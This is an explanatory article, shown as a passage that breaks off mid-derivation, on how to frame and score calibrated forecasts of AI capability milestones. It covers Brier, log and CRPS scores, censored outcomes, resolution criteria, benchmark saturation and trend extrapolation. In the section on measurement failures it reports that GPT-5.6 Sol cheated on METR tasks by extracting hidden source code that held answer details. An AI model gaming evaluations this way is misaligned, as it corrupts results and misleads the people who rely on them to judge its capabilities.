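# Calibrated forecasting of AI capability milestones over several years

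## What a calibrated forecast of an AI milestone is and how it is scored

A forecast of an AI milestone gives probabilities for when AI systems will be able to do a particular thing. The milestone can be narrow, such as reaching a certain score on a certain test, or as broad as doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Such forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites, panels of people with good prediction records, and models that extend past trends. Governments and companies use them to decide what to prepare for and by when. Many of the forecasts are for dates ten or more years away, so most of the people who publish them have not yet been able to check them against outcomes.

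Statisticians and meteorologists developed methods for scoring forecasts like these long before anyone wanted them for AI, and the methods carry over mostly unchanged. But long-range AI forecasts have far fewer outcomes to score. A weather service learns every day whether it rained, while someone who forecasts a ten-year milestone gets one result in ten years, which may be only that the milestone has not arrived yet.

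### Probabilities by a date, and distributions

The simplest forecast gives the probability that a milestone will be reached by a fixed date, such as a 40% chance by the end of 2030. A fuller forecast gives a probability distribution over all the possible outcomes, which may be arrival dates or the scores that the best system could have on a fixed date.

Forecasts often combine the probability that a milestone is reached with dates that assume it is. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75%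 by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because a product of medians need not be the median of the products. The unconditional probability reaches 50% around 2057, several years after the 2050 date that a headline would give.

To turn probabilities for several dates into a full distribution, the forecaster has to fit a cumulative curve to them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected three pairs of year and probability from each researcher they surveyed, fitted a gamma distribution (a curve over positive numbers with a long right tail) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The probabilities between and beyond the three points come from the choice of curve.

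A forecast of scores also converts into a forecast of dates, provided that the best score on record can only rise. The milestone "some system reaches score $s$" has then arrived by date $t$ exactly when the best score at $t$ is at least $s$:

$$P(\text{arrival of } s \text{ by } t) = P(\text{best score at } t \geq s).$$

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time the task takes a skilled human. The same panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours at 80% success, which amounts to roughly even odds of reaching a 3.4-hour milestone by then. The experts gave even odds of reaching an eight-hour milestone by 2030. Both answers are part of one underlying forecast, so a forecaster whose answers cannot fit on one set of curves has made a mistake.

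People's forecasts can differ widely between two equivalent forms of the same question. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50% date was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the same effect in an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, where fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and weight them equally. The wording of the milestone can matter even more. In the newest wave of their survey, with answers from December 2024, the 50% year was 2042 for "every task" and 2098 for "every occupation", according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

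Some forecasts are also conditional. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If there is such a slowdown, the forecast can't be scored, so a conditional forecast needs a rule for judging whether its condition was met as well as whether the milestone was reached.

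### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the milestones to which she gives a 70% chance should arrive on time. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one milestone that fails to arrive after a 70% forecast doesn't prove that she is miscalibrated. "A calibrated forecast" is shorthand for a forecast from a calibrated person or method. When forecasts are probability distributions, the outcome should fall below the 10th percentile about 10% of the time, below the median about half the time, and likewise for other percentiles.

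Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster sees μ and states exactly the right distribution. Another doesn't see μ and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes (mean 0, variance 2). Both pass the percentile check, but so do two more forecasters with biases built into their forecasts, so the check is not enough on its own.

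The forecaster who looks and the one who doesn't differ in sharpness, the narrowness of their distributions. Her 90% range is about 3.3 units wide and his is about 4.7. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce a narrow distribution by being overconfident.

Suppose Ann and Ben forecast whether each of 100 AI milestones will arrive within two years, and 30 of them do. Ann gives every milestone a 30% chance. Ben gives 20 of them a 90% chance, and 18 of those arrive. He gives the other 80 a 15% chance, and 12 of those arrive. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help a reader decide which milestones to prepare for.

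Ann's 30% is the base rate. Meteorologists call the base rate for a place and season climatology, and they can compute it from past records because the climate is fairly stable. Ann had no such record, so 30% would have been a good guess at best.

### Proper scores

Forecasters want a single score that reflects both calibration and sharpness. Using the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, with higher being better, would reward dishonest forecasts, as the *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus shows. For example, the honest probability that a fair die will come up six is about 17%. Over the six equally likely rolls, a forecaster who reports that probability averages 0.72 on this score, while one who claims 5% averages 0.80.

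A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if any other report gives her a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and Metaculus treat higher scores as better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the later literature treats lower scores as better. Lower scores are better in everything below.

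**The Brier score** is the squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the milestone arrived by the date and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2.$$

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the milestone arrives and 0.49 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$, her expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is smallest only when $p = q$, so the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery also add the squared error for the outcome "no", which doubles the score. A published Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

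**The log score** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\text{Log} = -\ln(\text{probability of the actual outcome}).$$

Under the log score, a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the milestone arrives and 1.20 if not. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. As Metaculus points out, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 when the forecaster is right, but worsens it by 2.3 when she is wrong. The same mistake worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events. The drawback for a forecaster with only a few dozen milestones is that one careless 1% forecast can outweigh the rest of her record.

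**The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** handles whole distributions. Write $F(y)$ for the forecast's probability that the outcome is at most $y$, and $x$ for the actual outcome. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(y) - \mathbf{1}\{y \geq x\}\right)^2 dy,$$

where the term $\mathbf{1}\{y \geq x\}$ is 1 from the actual outcome onwards and 0 before it. For arrival dates this is just the Brier score for "by this date", added up over every date. Suppose a forecaster states the probabilities below and the milestone arrives in 2029. In steps of a year:

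| By the end of | Forecast | Arrived? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| 2028 | 30% | no | 0.09 |
| 2029 | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| 2030 | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| 2031 | 100% | yes | 0.00 |

The CRPS is 0.30 years. For a forecast that names a single year, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so this forecaster did better than someone who named only 2030 and missed by one year. The CRPS also rewards probability placed near the actual year, which the log score does not. She put 20% on each of 2030 and 2031, so her log score would be 1.61 if the milestone arrived in either year, but her CRPS would be 0.50 for 2030 and 1.10 for 2031.

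When the forecast is a normal distribution over a benchmark score, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form. With $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative curve of the standard normal,

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

Suppose three forecasters all expect a best score of 60 points at the end of 2028, with different widths:

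| Standard deviation | CRPS if the score is 60 | CRPS if the score is 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.5 | 13.9 |
| 10 points | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| 20 points | 4.7 | 9.0 |

The narrow forecast scores better when its centre is right and much worse when its centre is off by 15 points. A forecaster can't do well in both columns at once, so the width has to reflect an honest estimate of how wrong the centre might be.

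### Skill, and the choice of baseline

A Brier score of 0.12 means little by itself, because some questions are easy. The skill score compares it with the score of a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score}}{\text{baseline score}}.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. In the 100-milestone example, Ann's average Brier score is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.12, so Ben's skill against the base rate is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or 0.43.

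If the baseline is instead a coin toss, 50% on everything, it scores 0.25. Ben's skill rises to 0.52, and Ann now has a skill of 0.16 even though she can't tell one milestone from another, so a claim of skill means little unless it names its baseline. Metaculus uses a flat baseline like this for one of its scores and acknowledges that it is easy to beat, so forecasters get solidly positive scores even on hard questions. For AI milestones, a baseline that is hard to beat is usually the old trend continued.

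Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the score inside them is proper. On a single question, a baseline forecast of 30% has a Brier score of 0.49 if the milestone arrives and 0.09 if it doesn't. The skill score divides the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's, so the same error lowers skill much more if the milestone doesn't arrive. A forecaster who believes 50% and wants the best expected skill should therefore state about 16%. This incentive fades as the number of independent questions grows, but it is safer to have forecasters compete on the plain score and to compute skill afterwards, over the whole set. Everyone should also answer the same questions, because otherwise a high score may only reflect an easy selection.

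### Milestones that have not arrived

At any given moment most long-range forecasts are still open, and scoring only the milestones that have arrived seriously distorts the results. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and 15 have arrived by 2028. All 15 count as "yes" and the other 85 have no answer yet, so the events she gave 40% appear to happen every time. Forecasters who expect everything early would look very accurate. Metaculus guards against a related problem on questions of the form "by 2030", which can close early only with a yes. It keeps counting the time between an early answer and the scheduled close, with a score of zero, so that nobody gains by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later.

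Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they call it right censoring. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, have a neat solution. Whoever does the scoring cuts the forecast off at the same point as the data: everything that the forecast says about dates after the scoring date $c$ collapses into one outcome, "not yet". If the milestone has indeed not arrived, the scores become

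$$\text{Log} = -\ln(1 - F(c)), \qquad \text{CRPS} = \int_0^{c} F(y)^2\, dy.$$

Forecasts can be scored provisionally before 2031. If 2028 ends without the milestone, the forecast that gave 10% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028 has a log score of −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and a CRPS so far of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A bolder forecast of 40% and 70% for the same dates scores 1.20 and 0.65.

The cutoff has to be a date that does not depend on the forecasts, such as a fixed calendar date. Some older methods instead reweight the observed arrivals to make up for the missing ones, which can reward the wrong forecast. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, methods that computed the weights from the forecast under test sometimes ranked the true distribution last of five. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) found in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that a common weighted version of the Brier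 score becomes improper when follow-up ends before every event has occurred. The bias favours forecasts that put events too early, which is a problem when scoring AI timelines.

No scoring rule can make up for outcomes that haven't been observed yet. Two forecasters who agree up to 2028 but differ widely about 2035 have identical scores at the end of 2028. Jonkers and colleagues make the same point about clinical studies, where two years of follow-up cannot test a five-year probability without extrapolation. Even the part of a forecast that can be tested may provide little evidence. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. If 2027 passes without this happening, they get a log score of 0.11, against 0.02 for someone who had said 2%. That difference is little evidence about whether the 50% chance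 they gave for 2047 was reasonable.

### Why a good record takes so long to establish

Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% probability to each of ten milestones, and all ten dates have passed. If she is calibrated, the expected number of milestones reached on time is seven, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 1.45, and the number will be between five and nine 92% of the time. For an overconfident forecaster whose "70%" milestones are reached on time only half the time, the number will be in that range 62% of the time, so ten forecasts are barely enough to distinguish the two. Estimating the hit rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 84 independent forecasts, all at 70%.

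Independence is the harder condition. AI milestones share causes: if spending on computing power grows faster than expected, or one training method works unusually well, many of them arrive early together. For $n$ questions whose outcomes all have a correlation $r$ with one another, the variance of the hit rate grows by a factor of $1 + (n-1)r$, so the questions carry only as much information as

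$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three. Adding more questions of the same sort hardly helps, because the formula levels off at $1/r$; a thousand of them would still be worth only 3.3. With three effective questions at 70%, the standard error of the hit rate is about 27 percentage points.

The 0.3 is an illustration, and the true figure surely varies between sets of questions, but the pattern of errors suggests that it isn't small. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public all expected slower progress than occurred. A single period of fast progress would be enough to produce those errors, and it would make a habitual optimist look calibrated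 on dozens of questions at once. Metaculus adjusts for this problem in its tournaments by changing the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others. A forecaster who publishes her own record can do something similar by grouping questions whose outcomes are closely linked and reporting the number of groups.

Long forecast horizons make this worse. Someone who has issued a ten-year forecast every year since 2010 has seven resolved forecasts by the end of 2026, but consecutive forecasts share nine of their ten years, and all seven cover 2016 to 2020. She effectively has between one and two independent observations, and nobody can yet show ten-year calibration for AI milestones from such a record. A forecaster who claims it is relying on her record at shorter horizons and on an argument that longer horizons behave the same way.

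## Choosing a milestone that can still be measured years later

A long-range forecaster has few outcomes to check her forecasts against, and she loses even those if nobody can tell afterwards whether a milestone arrived. This happens easily in AI because most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, saturate within years or even months of their introduction (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). Once a benchmark is saturated, the best models all score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer separate them. The forecaster therefore has to write down what will count as arrival, known as the resolution criteria, before she states any probabilities.

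### From a vague milestone to a resolvable one

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will be able to do a month of a software engineer's work on its own by the end of 2030. Two people could watch the same system in 2030 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

They might first disagree about the capability. A month of an engineer's work includes finding out what colleagues want and deciding what is worth building, and most tests include little of either. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's task horizon, like most benchmarks, uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that forecasts based on such tasks badly overestimate what AI can do in real work. In November 2026 METR added much longer and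 more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on some kinds of work, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the forecaster settles for well-specified software tasks, her milestone could arrive years before the vague one, and she should tell her readers so.

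For the test, she can pick METR's 50% task horizon and set the threshold at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. She also has to name the version of the test, because OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on Time Horizon 1.0 and 214 minutes on version 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January.

Scores also depend on the tools and computing budget the model gets. During such a test, a program called a scaffold, or harness, passes instructions to the model and carries out its actions. When METR ran the same tasks in different evaluation software, the task horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) asks forecasters to report the exact model, scaffold, tools, judge and computing budget behind the scores they use.

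Someone then has to decide whether the milestone has been reached. An outside body is safer than the developer, which has an interest in high scores for its own models. However, few outside bodies are fully independent. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure a model some time after release or skip it. The criteria therefore need a grace period for late results.

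The test may also go out of use before 2030. The simplest rule would cancel the forecast in that case, but this would bias the forecaster's record. Testers often retire a test because models have become too good for it, so cancelling would remove cases of fast progress and keep the slow ones. Even a crude fallback is better. The milestone might now read:

> By 31 December 2030, a developer has publicly released an AI model with a 50% task horizon of at least 160 hours. The horizon is METR's estimate, published by 30 June 2031, on the task suite it introduced in November 2026 or a later suite it uses in its place. The estimate must use METR's standard agent setup and count cheating as failure. If METR publishes no estimate for any leading model of 2030, or states that its suite cannot measure horizons of this length, three engineers decide instead. The forecaster names them now, and none may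 work for an AI developer. They write 20 new month-long tasks and fix the setup and budget in advance. The milestone has arrived if one public model from before the deadline completes at least ten of the tasks under those conditions.

The fallback is expensive and noisy. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete ten or more of the 20 tasks 59% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would do so 24% of the time. The forecaster has to allow for such errors in her probability, because she is now forecasting the rule's result.

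### Joining old and new measurements

A clear milestone is still hard to forecast if past systems have no scores on the same scale. Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public records but audited the records instead. He used the records as they stood on 12 August 2026 and selected 62 systems, 35 open-weight (anyone can download them) and 27 closed. For these systems, he collected 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections.

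His plan needed systems with both an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and a METR task horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems have compute estimates but no METR task horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a task horizon but 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. The gaps depend on what developers disclose, so a forecaster can't treat them as random. They are also widest among the most recent systems, where the forecast has to start.

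METR's Time Horizon 1.1 also supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative events in the record (73.2%). These 52 results share tasks, procedures and estimates of how long the tasks take people, so an error in any of those would affect many of the results. Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as if it drew equally on only 1.85 sources.

The audit also tested whether two versions of one measure can be joined. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks for version 1.1 and re-measured some of the older models:

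| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The weaker models went down and the stronger ones went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Costa fitted a line through seven systems with scores on both versions:

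$$\log_2(\text{new horizon}) = \alpha + \beta \log_2(\text{old horizon}).$$

If β were 1, every task horizon would change by the same factor and the growth rate would stay the same. Costa estimates β at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new one, or a factor of about 2.3.

Suppose a forecaster uses the doubling time from version 1.0, which was 165 days for models since 2023, to predict a milestone five doublings away on version 1.1. Without a correction, she would expect it in 825 days. Costa's slope reduces that to 684 days, and the ends of his interval give 808 and 594 days. Uncertainty about the link between the versions therefore spans seven months, and uncertainty about whether the trend will last would add to that.

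Combining old and new scores in one series can hide the effect of a version change. METR's trend since 2019 uses version 1.0 scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and version 1.1 scores for later models. Its doubling time stayed at 196 days after the change, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. A forecaster who checked only the longer trend would have thought the new version made no difference.

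The best protection is to run many of the same systems on both versions. With seven systems, testers can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31. Testers have to collect both measurements while the systems are still available. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them.

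A larger change of test makes even the diagnosis uncertain. Costa compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six systems tested on both. The slope was 1.312 on raw percentages but 0.976 after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

Costa acknowledges that he chose the audit's 62 systems himself, and he lists four that he left out, so his percentages describe only his sample. Developers may hold much denser private records. His fitted line also treats the old scores as exact. Noise in those scores usually flattens such a line, so the true slope may be steeper than 1.206. The paper is a preprint by one author, but METR's figures show the same pattern, so the point about versions doesn't rest on his sample alone.

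### How a measure can fail before the forecast date

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), or 98% according to OpenAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Forecasters could have recorded a 90% milestone as reached, but they could no longer use the test to define a harder milestone for 2030.

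The two scores also come from different sets of problems. The original set had 50, and the corrected version that Epoch AI (2026) describes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43. A 90% milestone therefore requires 45 correct answers on the old set and 39 on the new one. If more than five of the original answer keys had been wrong, a solver who got every problem right would still have scored below 90%. A forecaster should say whether corrections to a test apply to the milestone.

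A low starting score doesn't guarantee that a test will last. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, but suspected they had overestimated the difficulty. Almost every model scored near zero on the newest tests, which gave little evidence of how steeply scores would rise once models began to succeed. The rapid rise in Tier 4 scores is consistent with their suspicion, though unusually fast AI progress could also explain it.

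A score can also depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which a model must work out the rules and goals by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result for Astra of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra would have met a milestone of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 only with the Provider Adapter.

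OpenAI had already found in July that these features mattered (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Even so, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same.

ARC Prize will publish both kinds of result, because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions and the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A forecaster interested in the trend should choose the Standard harness, and one interested in what users can do should probably allow the maker's tools. A budget limit can unintentionally exclude one kind of result. Every Standard run of Astra cost more than $26,000, while four of the six adapter runs cost less than $20,000, so a $20,000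 limit would have allowed only adapter results.

A test can also become too easy to measure newer models precisely. METR estimates a task horizon from which tasks a model completes and which it fails, so it needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee reports that METR put the model's task horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

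Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol's task horizon hard to measure. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a task horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

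A milestone of 24 hours would have failed under the first rule and arrived under the other two. A milestone that named METR's standard rule would at least have had an answer. The forecaster could also require the lower end of the interval to pass the threshold. This guards against a lucky estimate but can delay arrival until the testers have written harder tasks. METR tried to catch up with a new suite in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update that introduced it, still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Earlier that year, a METR staff member guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that AI agents would have a task horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026, "if we could measure this". The guess can't be scored without that measurement.

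### What a joint index repairs and what it leaves open

One response to short-lived tests is to combine many of them on a single scale. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. Ho and colleagues describe the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

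Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

In their estimates, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 0.5, both would score about 99% or more, and if it were 3.5, both would score about 3% or less. Only the benchmark with a difficulty of 2 separates the two models. Because some models have taken several benchmarks, all the benchmarks can be placed on one scale, which allows comparisons between two models that never took the same test.

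Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by minimising the squared errors, with a small penalty on large parameter values. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to connect the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so they fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The published ECI uses the same approach on a different scale.

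A milestone stated as an ECI value can outlast any single test, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. The method also assumes nothing about how capability grows over time or with computing power, so any trend in the results comes from the benchmark scores. The capability estimates agree fairly well with METR's measurements, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the task horizon.

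But the index still needs new tests that are hard enough for the best models, and each time one is added the index is refitted, which can shift earlier estimates. A careful forecaster therefore specifies whether the first published value or the latest revision counts. The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Many of the scores come from outside sources that use different harnesses, so the problem with ARC-AGI-3 can recur inside the index.

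Two models with the same ECI can also differ on the task that a reader cares about. Claude models, for example, do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark with images. Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a given capability score means in practice. A task-based milestone is easier to interpret but may become unmeasurable, so for a long forecast it is worth publishing one milestone of each kind.

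The forecaster must also specify whose index the milestone uses. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR measured Anthropic's recent progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. A value on one index doesn't necessarily mean the same thing on the other.

### When only words define the milestone

No test covers "human-level AI", so forecasts of it depend on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues for the research group AI Impacts, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. In the survey a year earlier, those dates were 2060 and 2164.

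An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet at the 50% level it was 69 years later. This gap is about five times the 13 years by which the date for tasks moved between the two surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. At the 10% level, the wording changed the date by only ten years, from 2027 for tasks to 2037 for occupations. In the newest wave, the gap at the 50% level was still 56 years.

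Two published dates for "human-level AI" are hard to compare unless the questions matched, and a later survey shows that respondents changed their minds only if it repeats the earlier wording. A forecaster can test her own dates by answering both wordings of the question and explaining any gap between her two dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute made its own panel the judge of whether AGI exists. The panel's idea of AGI may change over the decades, so forecasters also have to predict how it will change. It helps to settle borderline cases when writing the milestone, such as whether a system counts if it can do every office job but can't nurse a patient, or if it costs more than the person it would replace.

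## Turning a trend into a forecast whose range widens with time

A milestone on a numerical scale usually has past scores, and the obvious forecast extends their trend. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index, the ECI, and calls the result a "naive forecast". The centre of such a forecast is easy to calculate, but the width of the range around it is harder because it depends on whether a departure from the trend in one period fades or lasts.

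The ECI will serve as the example. At half-year steps, the best score on record was:

| Mar 2023 | Sep 2023 | Mar 2024 | Sep 2024 | Mar 2025 | Sep 2025 | Mar 2026 | Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125.8 | 125.8 | 126.9 | 136.6 | 144.9 | 150.0 | 157.9 | 167 |

The last score, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from a later edition of the index. Scores can shift by a few points between editions, according to the dashboard Globaia.

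### Surprises that fade and surprises that last

The familiar method is to fit a straight line and treat each score's distance from the line as an independent error. Under that assumption, knowing that this September's score is three points above the line doesn't help predict how far next March's score will be from it. If the slope were known exactly, a forecast for five years ahead would be as certain as one for six months ahead. In practice the slope is an estimate, so the range widens a little with time.

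A random walk with drift starts from the latest score instead. In each period the score rises by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock that carries over into all later scores. Suppose a new training method adds four points more than usual in one half-year. Under the line model, the next scores should fall back towards the line, but under the random walk they keep the extra four points, and the next shock is added to them.

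The two models give these 80% ranges for the ECI:

| Model | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Line with independent errors | 176 ± 7 | 226 ± 12 |
| Random walk with drift | 179 ± 9 | 226 ± 28 |

The line model and the random walk give the same central forecast after five years, but the random walk's range is more than twice as wide. This difference matters most to someone preparing for an unlikely outcome. The chance that the best score will still be below 200 in September 2031 is about 1% on the line model and about 12% on the random walk.

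The ECI scores look more like the random walk. The fitted line is below the first score, above the next five and below the last two, whereas independent errors would tend to switch sides more often. The line also gives 164 for September 2026, three points below the actual score. It therefore predicts a gain of only three points by March 2027, about half the average, simply because recent progress has been fast.

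Eight scores are too few to show which model is right, and most records of technological progress are nearly as short. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that most of their cost series for industrial products were too short for the standard statistical tests, so they judged the models by how well they forecast. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

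### How fast the range should widen

Farmer and Lafond's formula for the forecast error takes only a few steps to derive. Let $y_n$ be the latest value, $\mu$ the true drift per period, and $K$ the standard deviation of the shock in each period. The shocks are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. After $t$ more periods,

$$y_{n+t} = y_n + \mu t + (\text{sum of } t \text{ future shocks}).$$

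The forecaster doesn't know $\mu$, so she uses the average of the last $m$ changes:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{y_n - y_{n-m}}{m}.$$

Her forecast is $y_n + \hat{\mu}t$. Subtracting it from the actual value leaves the error:

$$\text{error} = t(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + (\text{sum of } t \text{ future shocks}).$$

Each future shock has variance $K^2$, so the sum of $t$ of them has variance $K^2 t$. The estimated drift averages $m$ past changes, which gives it a variance of $K^2/m$. Multiplying the drift error by $t$ multiplies its variance by $t^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

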